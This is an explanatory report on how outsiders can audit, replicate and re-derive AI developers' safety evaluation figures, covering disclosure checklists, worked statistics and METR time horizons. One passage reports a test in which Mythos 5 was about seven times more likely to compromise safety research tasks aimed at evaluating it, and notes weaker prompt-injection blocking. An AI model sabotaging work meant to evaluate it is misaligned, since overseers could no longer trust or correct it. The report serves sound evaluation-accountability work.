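# Auditing and Re-deriving AI Developers' Safety Evaluation Claims

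## What it means to audit or re-derive a safety figure

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish some of the results. Each published figure or conclusion is a safety evaluation claim. It may be a number (the model succeeded in 36% of simulated attacks) or a judgement (the model has not reached the level at which the company promised to act). Auditing a claim means that someone other than its producer checks it against the records and a stated standard. Re-deriving it means recomputing the figure from the recorded data by the documented method. Both depend on provenance, the record that traces a published figure back to the data, method and people that produced it.

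Most such claims appear in one of two documents. A system card is published with a model and reports its tests and safety findings. A risk report is a longer argument that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level, often with passages redacted. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes both. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. The report covers the ways a model could cause catastrophe, the test results, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI called the reports valuable for transparency but said they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

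A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards. OpenAI uses two. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the areas the company tracks this way, including biological and chemical capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. These definitions are in words, so somebody at the company still has to decide what test score corresponds to "significantly help".

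Four outside organisations do much of the checking and measuring. METR is a non-profit that reviews developers' risk arguments and estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects benchmark results and uses them to estimate a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

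### The chain behind a claim

Going from a worry about some harm to a published sentence about it takes several separate steps, and each step needs its own record.

| Link | Record it needs | How a gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A dated account of who could do what harm with the model, and what stops them now | A score with no stated danger attached to it |
| Test | Task files with a version number, and the reason these tasks stand for the threat | Two figures share a test's name but come from different tasks |
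| Model version | An identifier for the exact saved model, and a list of the safeguards switched on | "The model" could mean any of several |
| Harness and elicitation | Code, prompts, tools, limits on time and money, number of attempts | A low score that may reflect low effort |
| Raw runs | Every transcript, crashed runs included, with error messages | A percentage without a count, or counts that do not add up |
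| Grading | The marking scheme, the graders' instructions, their error rate | Two readers of one transcript disagree about whether the model succeeded |
| Aggregation | The script that turns graded runs into a figure, and the rules for leaving runs out | An outsider with the same data gets a different number |
| Threshold | Exact wording, date, and the result that counts as crossing | People on both sides cite the same result |
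| Conclusion | A memo that names the evidence, the people who decided and any dissent | A verdict that no listed result supports |

The first two links are important because developers can't directly test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe. They test something related instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its scalable evaluations as measures of "proxies" for whether a risk has reached a new tier. A proxy is only as good as the stated reason for choosing it, and without that reason, a reader can't tell what a change in the score means.

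Developers also replace their tests as models outgrow them. This threatens methodological continuity, which means producing new figures in a way that makes them comparable with earlier ones. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with other tests of autonomy, which it considered a stronger assessment. They may well have been stronger, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs the old and new tests on the same model and records both results.

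A developer may test one version of a model and release another. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists the versions a developer might test: a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from the middle of training, a checkpoint representative of the launch model, one with its refusals relaxed, a stand-in for the deployed model, or the configuration that customers use. The paper asks for a scope statement with every claim and gives an invented example for a test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In it, the developer reports testing launch-candidate checkpoint 3.2.1 offline, with refusals relaxed, all other safeguards off, and no worked examples or tools for acting over many steps. The developer also discloses that nobody had estimated how often the grading model made mistakes. This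 four-line statement would answer most of a checker's first questions.

The harness is the software around a model in a test: its tools, prompts, memory and limits. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Weak elicitation is hard to detect from outside because a poorly elicited model and an incapable one produce the same low score. In the same October 2024 entry, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (take several answers and keep the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (have the model write out its reasoning first). It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. OpenAI's rule is to treat a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. On that view, a low score is weak evidence of safety until the reader knows how thorough the elicitation was.

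Thresholds can be ambiguous even when the developer has written them carefully. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had a threshold for AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. After readers pointed out unclear language, Anthropic explained in April that it meant a doubling of progress in what AI systems can do, but that the phrase could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly, since researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make the field move twice as fast.

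Arithmetic can't reproduce the last link, from test results to a safety conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims (the model scored so much on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough, or its safeguards are adequate), and safety conclusions are nearly always normative. OpenAI states that its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal evaluations and expert assessments in announcing that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, builds its case about misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) from eight numbered claims with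 graded wording, such as "unlikely" for one outcome and "very unlikely" for another. An outsider with full access could recompute the test results behind such phrases, but whether those results justify "very unlikely" would still be open to argument.

A reader also needs information from outside the chain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who did the testing and with what expertise, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also proposes that the report state when the result expires, for example after substantial further training of the model.

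### Eighteen successes in fifty runs

An invented case shows how much one missing record can matter. A developer tests its model on a simulated company network 50 times and counts a run as a success if the model reaches a particular server. The model succeeds in 18 runs and fails in 24. The other 8 runs crash. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 40%.

If the crashed runs count as failures, the rate is 18/50, or 36%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around a rate *p* from *n* runs is

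*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here gives 0.36 ± 0.13, or roughly 23% to 49%. If the developer drops the crashed runs, the same 18 successes are out of 42.

| Treatment of the 8 crashed runs | Success rate | 95% interval | Against the 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 18 of 50 = 36% | 23–49% | Below |
| Leave them out | 18 of 42 = 43% | 28–58% | Above |
| Run them again | 18 to 26 of 50 = 36–52% | Depends on the new runs | Either |

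The conclusion therefore depends on an undocumented rule about crashes. The developer doesn't need to drop all eight, since leaving out six gives 18 of 44, or 41%.

Whether to exclude the crashed runs or count them as failures depends on why they crashed. If a power cut took down the test server, those runs contain no information about the model and should be left out. If the model caused the crash, say with a clumsy scan that overloaded the network, a real attack would have failed at the same point, so the runs should count as failures. The error messages would show which happened. If a system card reports only "36%", readers can't tell that someone had to decide how to count the crashed runs.

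The example also has a second unwritten rule, which is how to act when the interval includes the threshold. Both intervals include 40%, so neither count shows whether the model's true rate is above or below it. A developer that goes by the central figure would add safeguards in one case but not the other. One that adds them unless the whole interval is below 40% would do so in both cases, and one that waits until the whole interval is above 40% would do so in neither. OpenAI describes something like the most cautious of these approaches, in that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. More runs would narrow the interval, but at a measured rate of 36%, the top of the interval drops below 40% only after about 550 runs.

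### Four kinds of check

Re-derivation is the narrowest check. Someone takes the 50 graded runs, applies the documented rule for crashes, and checks whether the division gives 36%. This requires no access to the model and takes almost no effort once the data are available, but it carries over any earlier mistakes. If the grader marked five failures as successes, the recomputed figure will still match the published one.

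Replication means running the evaluation again and comparing the new result with the published one. It needs the same model version and harness, and it can expose errors that recomputing would not, such as a faulty test environment. However, the two results can differ by chance. Two batches of 50 runs from a model whose true rate is 36% will fall within about 19 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A second batch with 24 successes (48%) would therefore be compatible with the first, even though it is on the other side of the threshold. Unless the replicator states in advance how large a difference counts as a failure, both parties can say the result supports them.

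An audit checks a claim against both the records and a standard. If the developer's own protocol required it to repeat crashed runs, but it counted them as failures, someone could re-derive the 36% exactly and the claim would still fail the audit. If the developer lost its logs and an outside tester then ran the exercise afresh and got 37%, the replication would give the claim some support, but nobody could audit or re-derive it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI audit" more broadly, to include both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust, since an auditor who sees only the records the company provides can catch mistakes more easily than deceit.

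In a review of the argument, the auditor takes the figures as given and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. In the example, 36% is the chance of success per attempt. An attacker who can try five times, with the same independent chance each time, gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. If the threat model includes patient attackers, "below 40%, so no extra safeguards" is a bad argument even if the figure passes every other check. A conclusion can also hold when the figure is wrong. A developer that adds safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 40% makes the same decision at 36% as at 43%, so miscalculating one as the other doesn't change the outcome. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers one part of an Anthropic risk report, is largely a check of this kind, and METR tries to mark where its conclusions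 draw on nonpublic evidence.

"Independently checked" can describe any of the four, so readers learn little from the phrase unless they know which check someone made and which links of the chain it covered.

### Why developers hold evidence back

Some of the material is dangerous. The transcript of a successful biological-weapons test may contain the instructions the test is meant to detect, and a detailed account of a company's safeguards helps people who want to get round them. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gave two reasons for its redactions: misuse, and commercial sensitivity where the public benefit of disclosure did not outweigh the harm. The 2026 policy lists four: legal obligations, including contracts with third parties; intellectual property such as training methods; public safety; and the privacy of individuals.

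Test contamination is another reason for developers to keep their tests secret. Models learn from text collected from the internet, so published test tasks and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders can't check it for bad questions.

These are all respectable reasons for withholding details, and Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. But misuse concerns cover the threat model, tasks and transcripts, contamination concerns cover the tasks and answer keys, and trade secrets cover the model version and much of the harness and elicitation. That leaves the threshold, the conclusion and some percentages, so an outsider can review part of the argument but re-derive almost nothing.

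Outsiders also cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it keeps dangerous instructions from a terrorist or spares the company embarrassment. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, but warns that in many cases this will be "very high-level". Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets readers tell whether the company softened or left out bad results.

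The usual proposal is to let a few people see the evidence in confidence. In the 2025 pilot, METR and an internal team at Anthropic received all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose making confidential review part of a rule for research papers. Authors would publish their evidence where that is safe and show it to a confidential panel where it isn't. If they could do neither, the claim could stay in the paper as context but could no longer support a statement such as "below threshold". Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate the objection that companies would stop submitting papers, and reply that if a claim can't survive even confidential review, that is itself informative about the claim.

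That answer is persuasive for most claims but harder to accept for the most serious ones. The tests that a company can't show anyone are likely to concern the worst weapons, so the rule would leave the public with the weakest statements about the most serious dangers. The alternative is a strong statement that nobody outside the company can check, and it is hard to see why a reader should prefer that. Where confidential review is possible, the public still can't see the data, so its confidence depends on who the reviewers were, what they saw and whether they were free to disagree.

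## What developers' published documents disclose

Most people who want to check a safety evaluation claim have only the developer's published documents to work from. Several research groups have compared those documents with checklists, marking each item as fully reported, partly reported or not reported. The results show whether an outsider would have enough information to re-derive or replicate a figure, but not whether the figure is right.

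### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers differ most in whether they report such tests at all. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' disclosures about a leading model from each.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests and some method |
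| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests and some method |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Tests, with the method in a separate paper |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Tests and some method | Tests and some method | Nothing | Tests and some method |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A statement that Meta tested | Tests and some method | Nothing | Nothing |
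| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

"Nothing" means the institute found no mention of such tests, and a developer may have run some without publishing them. Z.ai disclosed that it ran its final safety tests on the version it released, but did not say what the tests were.

Even when developers report their results, readers need enough detail to interpret them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, the scores, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation. A developer can leave hazardous details out of the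 public report and still get credit if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in a published statement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists many of the same basics for tests of any kind, including the purpose, the method, the configuration tested and the uncertainty.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry. For most tests, two analysts separately scored every criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but only one analyst did this first round for Gemini.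 All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so the exercise doesn't show how consistently outsiders would apply it.

Scores varied between tests within the same report. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best score that any report achieved on each criterion, 16 of 23 were at least partially satisfied and eight fully (some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as human or automatic grading). Competitors therefore already publish a good part of what any one company leaves out, which makes it hard to attribute those omissions to security concerns.

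No report met the other seven criteria. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The Claude Opus 4 report, for instance, gave a score on 33 private "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Without an example, a reader can't tell whether these test factual recall or the ability to plan, which have quite different implications for risk. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed, which would reveal little and leave the other 32 uncontaminated.

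Elicitation was still poorly reported a year later. In *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two outside coders reviewed 41 documents: 21 from seven organisations that release models, and 20 evaluation papers. Only 13% reported an elicitation budget (the effort or computing that the testers put in).

### One item worked through: the answer format

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. One STREAM criterion is that a report should describe the type of question and the scoring, and note any departure from the test's usual method. OpenAI disclosed that it tested o3 on a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, but didn't explain how using this version might affect the result.

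SecureBio later ran o3 and its predecessor o1 on the version it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Pick every correct answer (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling and so could no longer separate the two models. However, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the 59% and the 44% aren't directly comparable. The relevant comparison is within each row, and whether o3 looks like an advance depends on the format. For ProtocolQA,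 OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions, so it evidently could have flagged the virology format too.

### Who did the testing

Developers disclose even less about the circumstances of a test. Staufer and colleagues, whose proposed audit cards would record those circumstances, manually scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, including reports from developers and outside testers. They scored each report on nine components, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

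The average score was 0.86. Reports scored comparatively well on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They scored badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and who paid them. Twelve of the 20 reports described the testers' expertise, but only three gave their background. Practice varied a lot even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

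Brundage and colleagues found a related problem in system cards, which often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. "External experts tested the model" is weak evidence if the reader doesn't know whether the experts had a week with a version whose refusals were switched off or an afternoon with the public chatbot.

### Set-up records for 100,000 results

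Reading documents by hand is slow, so the studies above cover a few dozen at most. Reuel, Chim and colleagues automated part of this work in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Their website combines a shared database of test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. Safety is only one of its 18 benchmark categories, so the figures mostly describe AI evaluation reporting in general.

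The site puts a reproducibility flag on any result that lacks the settings someone would need to run the test again. The basic settings are the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum number of tokens, which limits the length of its answer. For agentic tests, where the model works through many steps with tools, the site also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Write pop(*f*, *r*) = 1 if field *f* is filled in for result *r*, and 0 if it is blank. The flag is then

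*G*(*r*) = 1 − ∏ pop(*f*, *r*)

with the product taken over all the required fields. One blank field makes the product 0 and the flag 1, so a result escapes the flag only if every field is there.

Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for required fields and flagged 48,698 of them (96.5%) as incomplete. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic tests, the plan and the limits were always missing. About 3.5% of the combinations had complete records. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* gives this share as roughly 3%. Even evaluations with complete records may be impossible to repeat exactly, because the required fields don't include the random seed or the hardware.

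On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, against 16.6% for third parties. The zero may be misleading, because the site depends on contributed records, automatic conversion and scraped leaderboards. A developer could state the temperature in a system card and still be counted as having left it blank. The guide describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made", but Reuel and colleagues are more careful and accept that a blank can also mean that nobody captured the information. It is safer to conclude that developers' settings rarely reach the public database. That makes their results harder to check, but it is less serious than never publishing the settings.

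Another of the site's headline figures, that the median benchmark has three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%), needs even more caution. It mainly shows that the automatic tool that fills most of the fields hasn't yet covered most benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description from the tool. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, the 64 with such a description score 93% and the rest score 11%.

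The site is more informative about disagreement between testers, although only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different settings probably explain much of that gap, but without the settings, a reader can't confirm this or decide which score to use.

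### Support for claims in words

Many safety claims contain no numbers and can't be assessed with a database of settings. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers and hobbyists share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project.

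| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The 95% interval for the first figure is 33.5% to 42.8%. It reflects chance in which claims were sampled but does not account for how a different reader might have graded them.

These percentages don't apply to the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A Hugging Face card may be a page or two by a small team, and HELM's reports come from university researchers who test other people's models. A frontier system card can run past 140 pages and include tests that no hobbyist could run. The gap between safety claims and other claims is more likely to appear in frontier cards too, because "this model is safe for general use" is harder to support than "this model scores 71% on this benchmark", whoever writes it. Checking this would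 require grading the claims in those cards.

### Whether the results support the conclusion

Leaving out the reasoning behind a safety conclusion is a bigger problem than leaving out test settings. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published strong test results alongside the conclusion that the model was safe, and mostly didn't explain how they got from the results to that conclusion.

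Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests and compared them with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Google nevertheless placed the model below its alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Its stated reason was that the model didn't yet consistently or completely get people through the main bottlenecks.

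Gemini beat experts on half the tests, but Google may well have been right not to count this as a warning. The tests were multiple choice, and producing a weapon takes practical skills that such questions don't measure. The human virology scores also came from a harder version of the test, which makes Gemini look better by comparison than it was. But readers had to work this out themselves, and Google didn't say what score would have changed its mind, so it isn't clear what result on these tests would have counted as a warning.

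The other two companies had only partly dealt with this. OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds" for its tests, but the o3 report didn't state them. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole. They ask only that it name in advance a set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, which it could revise later.

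Some 2026 documents do better. Anthropic's August risk report numbers its claims, so a critic can point to the step that fails. But outsiders still can't see most of the evidence behind such arguments. Vishwarupe and colleagues looked at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations. Key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and the capability tests relied heavily on internal methods, so third parties couldn't reproduce the safety-relevant claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently available.

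*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reaches a similar view of a later card. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

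Simula's strongest criticism is that Anthropic disclosed unfavourable results quietly, "beneath a reassuring headline". In a UK AI Security Institute test included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks (work against attempts to evaluate its behaviour). The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text the model reads) and at handling self-harm risks. Most checklists would miss the presentation problem because the results are in the document. The sevenfold figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

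Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limits on reproduction in the OpenAI and Google cards. It rated Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google on comparisons with competitors' models and on contamination, even though Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. It also reported that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. If an outside tester gets a lower score than the published one, the published score may be too high, or the safeguard may have lowered the tester's result.

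It isn't clear whether reporting is improving overall. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found a decline, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100 and the flagship developers had dropped by 9 points. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, as the index covers much more than safety tests. A system card can also get longer and still leave out the test settings.

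### A reproducibility rule for research papers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to make authors document their safety claims. The rule would cover papers on models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations, the thresholds in European and Californian law. It would also cover papers that report any test of a listed dangerous capability, whatever the model's size. Only normative claims would need documentation, so a benchmark score alone would be exempt.

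Alongside the scope statement, authors would list the evidence needed to check each claim and say whether it is public, open only to the confidential panel, or closed to all outsiders. Reviewers could challenge how the evidence is classified and would also look for confidence intervals on every numerical safety claim.

One objection is the extra work. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need minutes to establish that the rule doesn't apply to them, and that the rest might need several hours, which seems modest next to the work of running the tests. The confidential panel would take more resources, since NeurIPS lacks the secure facilities and legal agreements for it. The plan is to start with the paperwork alone, then try a panel of five to seven people in the second year on at most five papers, with national AI institutes and groups such as METR as hosts. Public labels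 and sanctions would follow in the third year.

The more serious objection is misuse, which developers already give as a reason for redactions. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that ethics boards already review confidential patient data and that security teams examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. Confidential reviewers could still leak material or be too close to the companies. The proposal therefore limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national institutes, logs their access, and bars anyone who has collaborated with the authors in the past five years. Few people are qualified to judge these tests, and many of them have worked with the companies, so a stricter rule on conflicts makes the panel harder to fill.

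The proposal's main limitation is that developers publish system cards and risk reports on their own websites and don't need a conference to accept them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. That incentive may bring some research papers under the proposal, but it wouldn't have affected the Fable 5 card, which only Anthropic or a disclosure law could have changed.

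### How far to trust a checklist score

Two surveys disagree about whether the Gemini 2.5 Pro card compares the model with human experts. The Future of Life Institute lists human and expert baselines among the details in the card's section on biology and chemistry, but Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts in the card's results. Google may have revised the card between the two readings, or the two groups may have counted different things as a baseline.

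Angulo and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree (*P*ₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (*P*ₑ). In its simplest form,

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On 29 of their documents, the median kappa across the checklist items was 0.21, and the best item reached 0.35. When a single coder repeated the work, kappa was 0.84. So each coder was fairly consistent, but the two were applying the checklist differently. They disagreed mainly about when an item applied to a document, and less about what the document stated.

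Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most documents, if one answer dominates. Suppose two coders each mark an item "not reported" in 90% of documents. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Angulo and colleagues had planned for this and also used a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers. Three of the five items where no single answer dominated passed the agreement threshold they had set in advance. Their broad finding that few documents report elicitation budgets is probably sound, since the share stayed below 25% in every group of documents. Ranking two developers whose scores on such a checklist differ by a few points would be much less reliable.

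Even perfectly reliable coding would measure only reporting. Staufer and colleagues would give a report full marks on review if its authors explained that nobody had reviewed it. McCaslin and colleagues likewise limit STREAM to the quality of reporting, and add that outsiders may be unable to replicate even tests reported in great detail if those tests used private versions of a model. A developer could fill in every field, including intervals, for a test whose automatic grader had marked wrong answers as right. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They avoid letter grades for that reason, but admit they can't fully prevent it.

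A developer can publish a sparse document about sound evaluations. Several developers share test details privately with national AI institutes, and a company might show an institute every transcript and then publish two paragraphs. Those paragraphs would score close to zero on most of these checklists. Under STREAM, the company could recover some credit, but only if the institute confirmed in the published report that it had seen the missing details.

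## Recomputing published figures and checking continuity between versions

Outsiders can recompute very few of the figures in system cards, because developers seldom publish the graded runs behind them. The main exception is METR's time horizon, which developers cite and forecasters extrapolate to guess when AI systems will manage projects that take people months. METR keeps its current estimates on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which links to the analysis code and the raw data. Anyone can use these to try to reproduce the published number from the recorded successes and failures.

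Checking the tasks themselves is much harder. METR introduced a set of 228 tasks in January 2026, and in a note that March, METR (2026) reported that 34 of them (15%) have public instructions and solutions. For the other 194, readers have to trust that the instructions were clear and the grading was right.

| Version | What METR changed | What readers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 (March 2025) | First release, with 170 tasks | Paper, analysis code, data |
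| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 228 tasks, new test software, 14 models scored again | Code, data for both versions, counts of changed tasks, 34 tasks in full |
| Correction of 3 March 2026 | One term in the curve-fitting | Old and new formulas, a before-and-after comparison for all models |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks, a new model of capability | A post with appendices on task difficulty, diagnostics and modelling |

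### From human working time to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 50% as the main success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it more loosely, as based on the longest task the model can complete. That calculation would give a different number, because a model can occasionally succeed at tasks far beyond its horizon.

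The first step is to find out how long each task takes a person. One or more skilled people do the task while being timed, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 5 hours, while the ordinary average is 7.3. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time.

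Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls along an S-shaped curve as the human time *t* gets longer:

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because at *t* = *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope *β* controls how quickly success drops off. For each model separately, METR finds the *h* and *β* that make the recorded results most likely, which means maximising

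Σ *w*[*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)]

over all the tasks. *S* is the share of attempts that the model passed. The weight *w* is 1/√*n* for a task in a family of *n* similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Take a model with *h* = 320 minutes and, for illustration, *β* = 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 92% |
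| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 1,280 minutes (over 21 hours) | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *β* log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4, so

*t* = 320 × 2^(−1.386/0.6) ≈ 65 minutes

The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same ratio that METR's original paper reported for real models. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and on this curve the 98% horizon is less than four minutes. The 80% and 98% horizons are calculated from *h* and *β* rather than measured separately, so an error in the fitted slope shifts them even if the 50% point is right.

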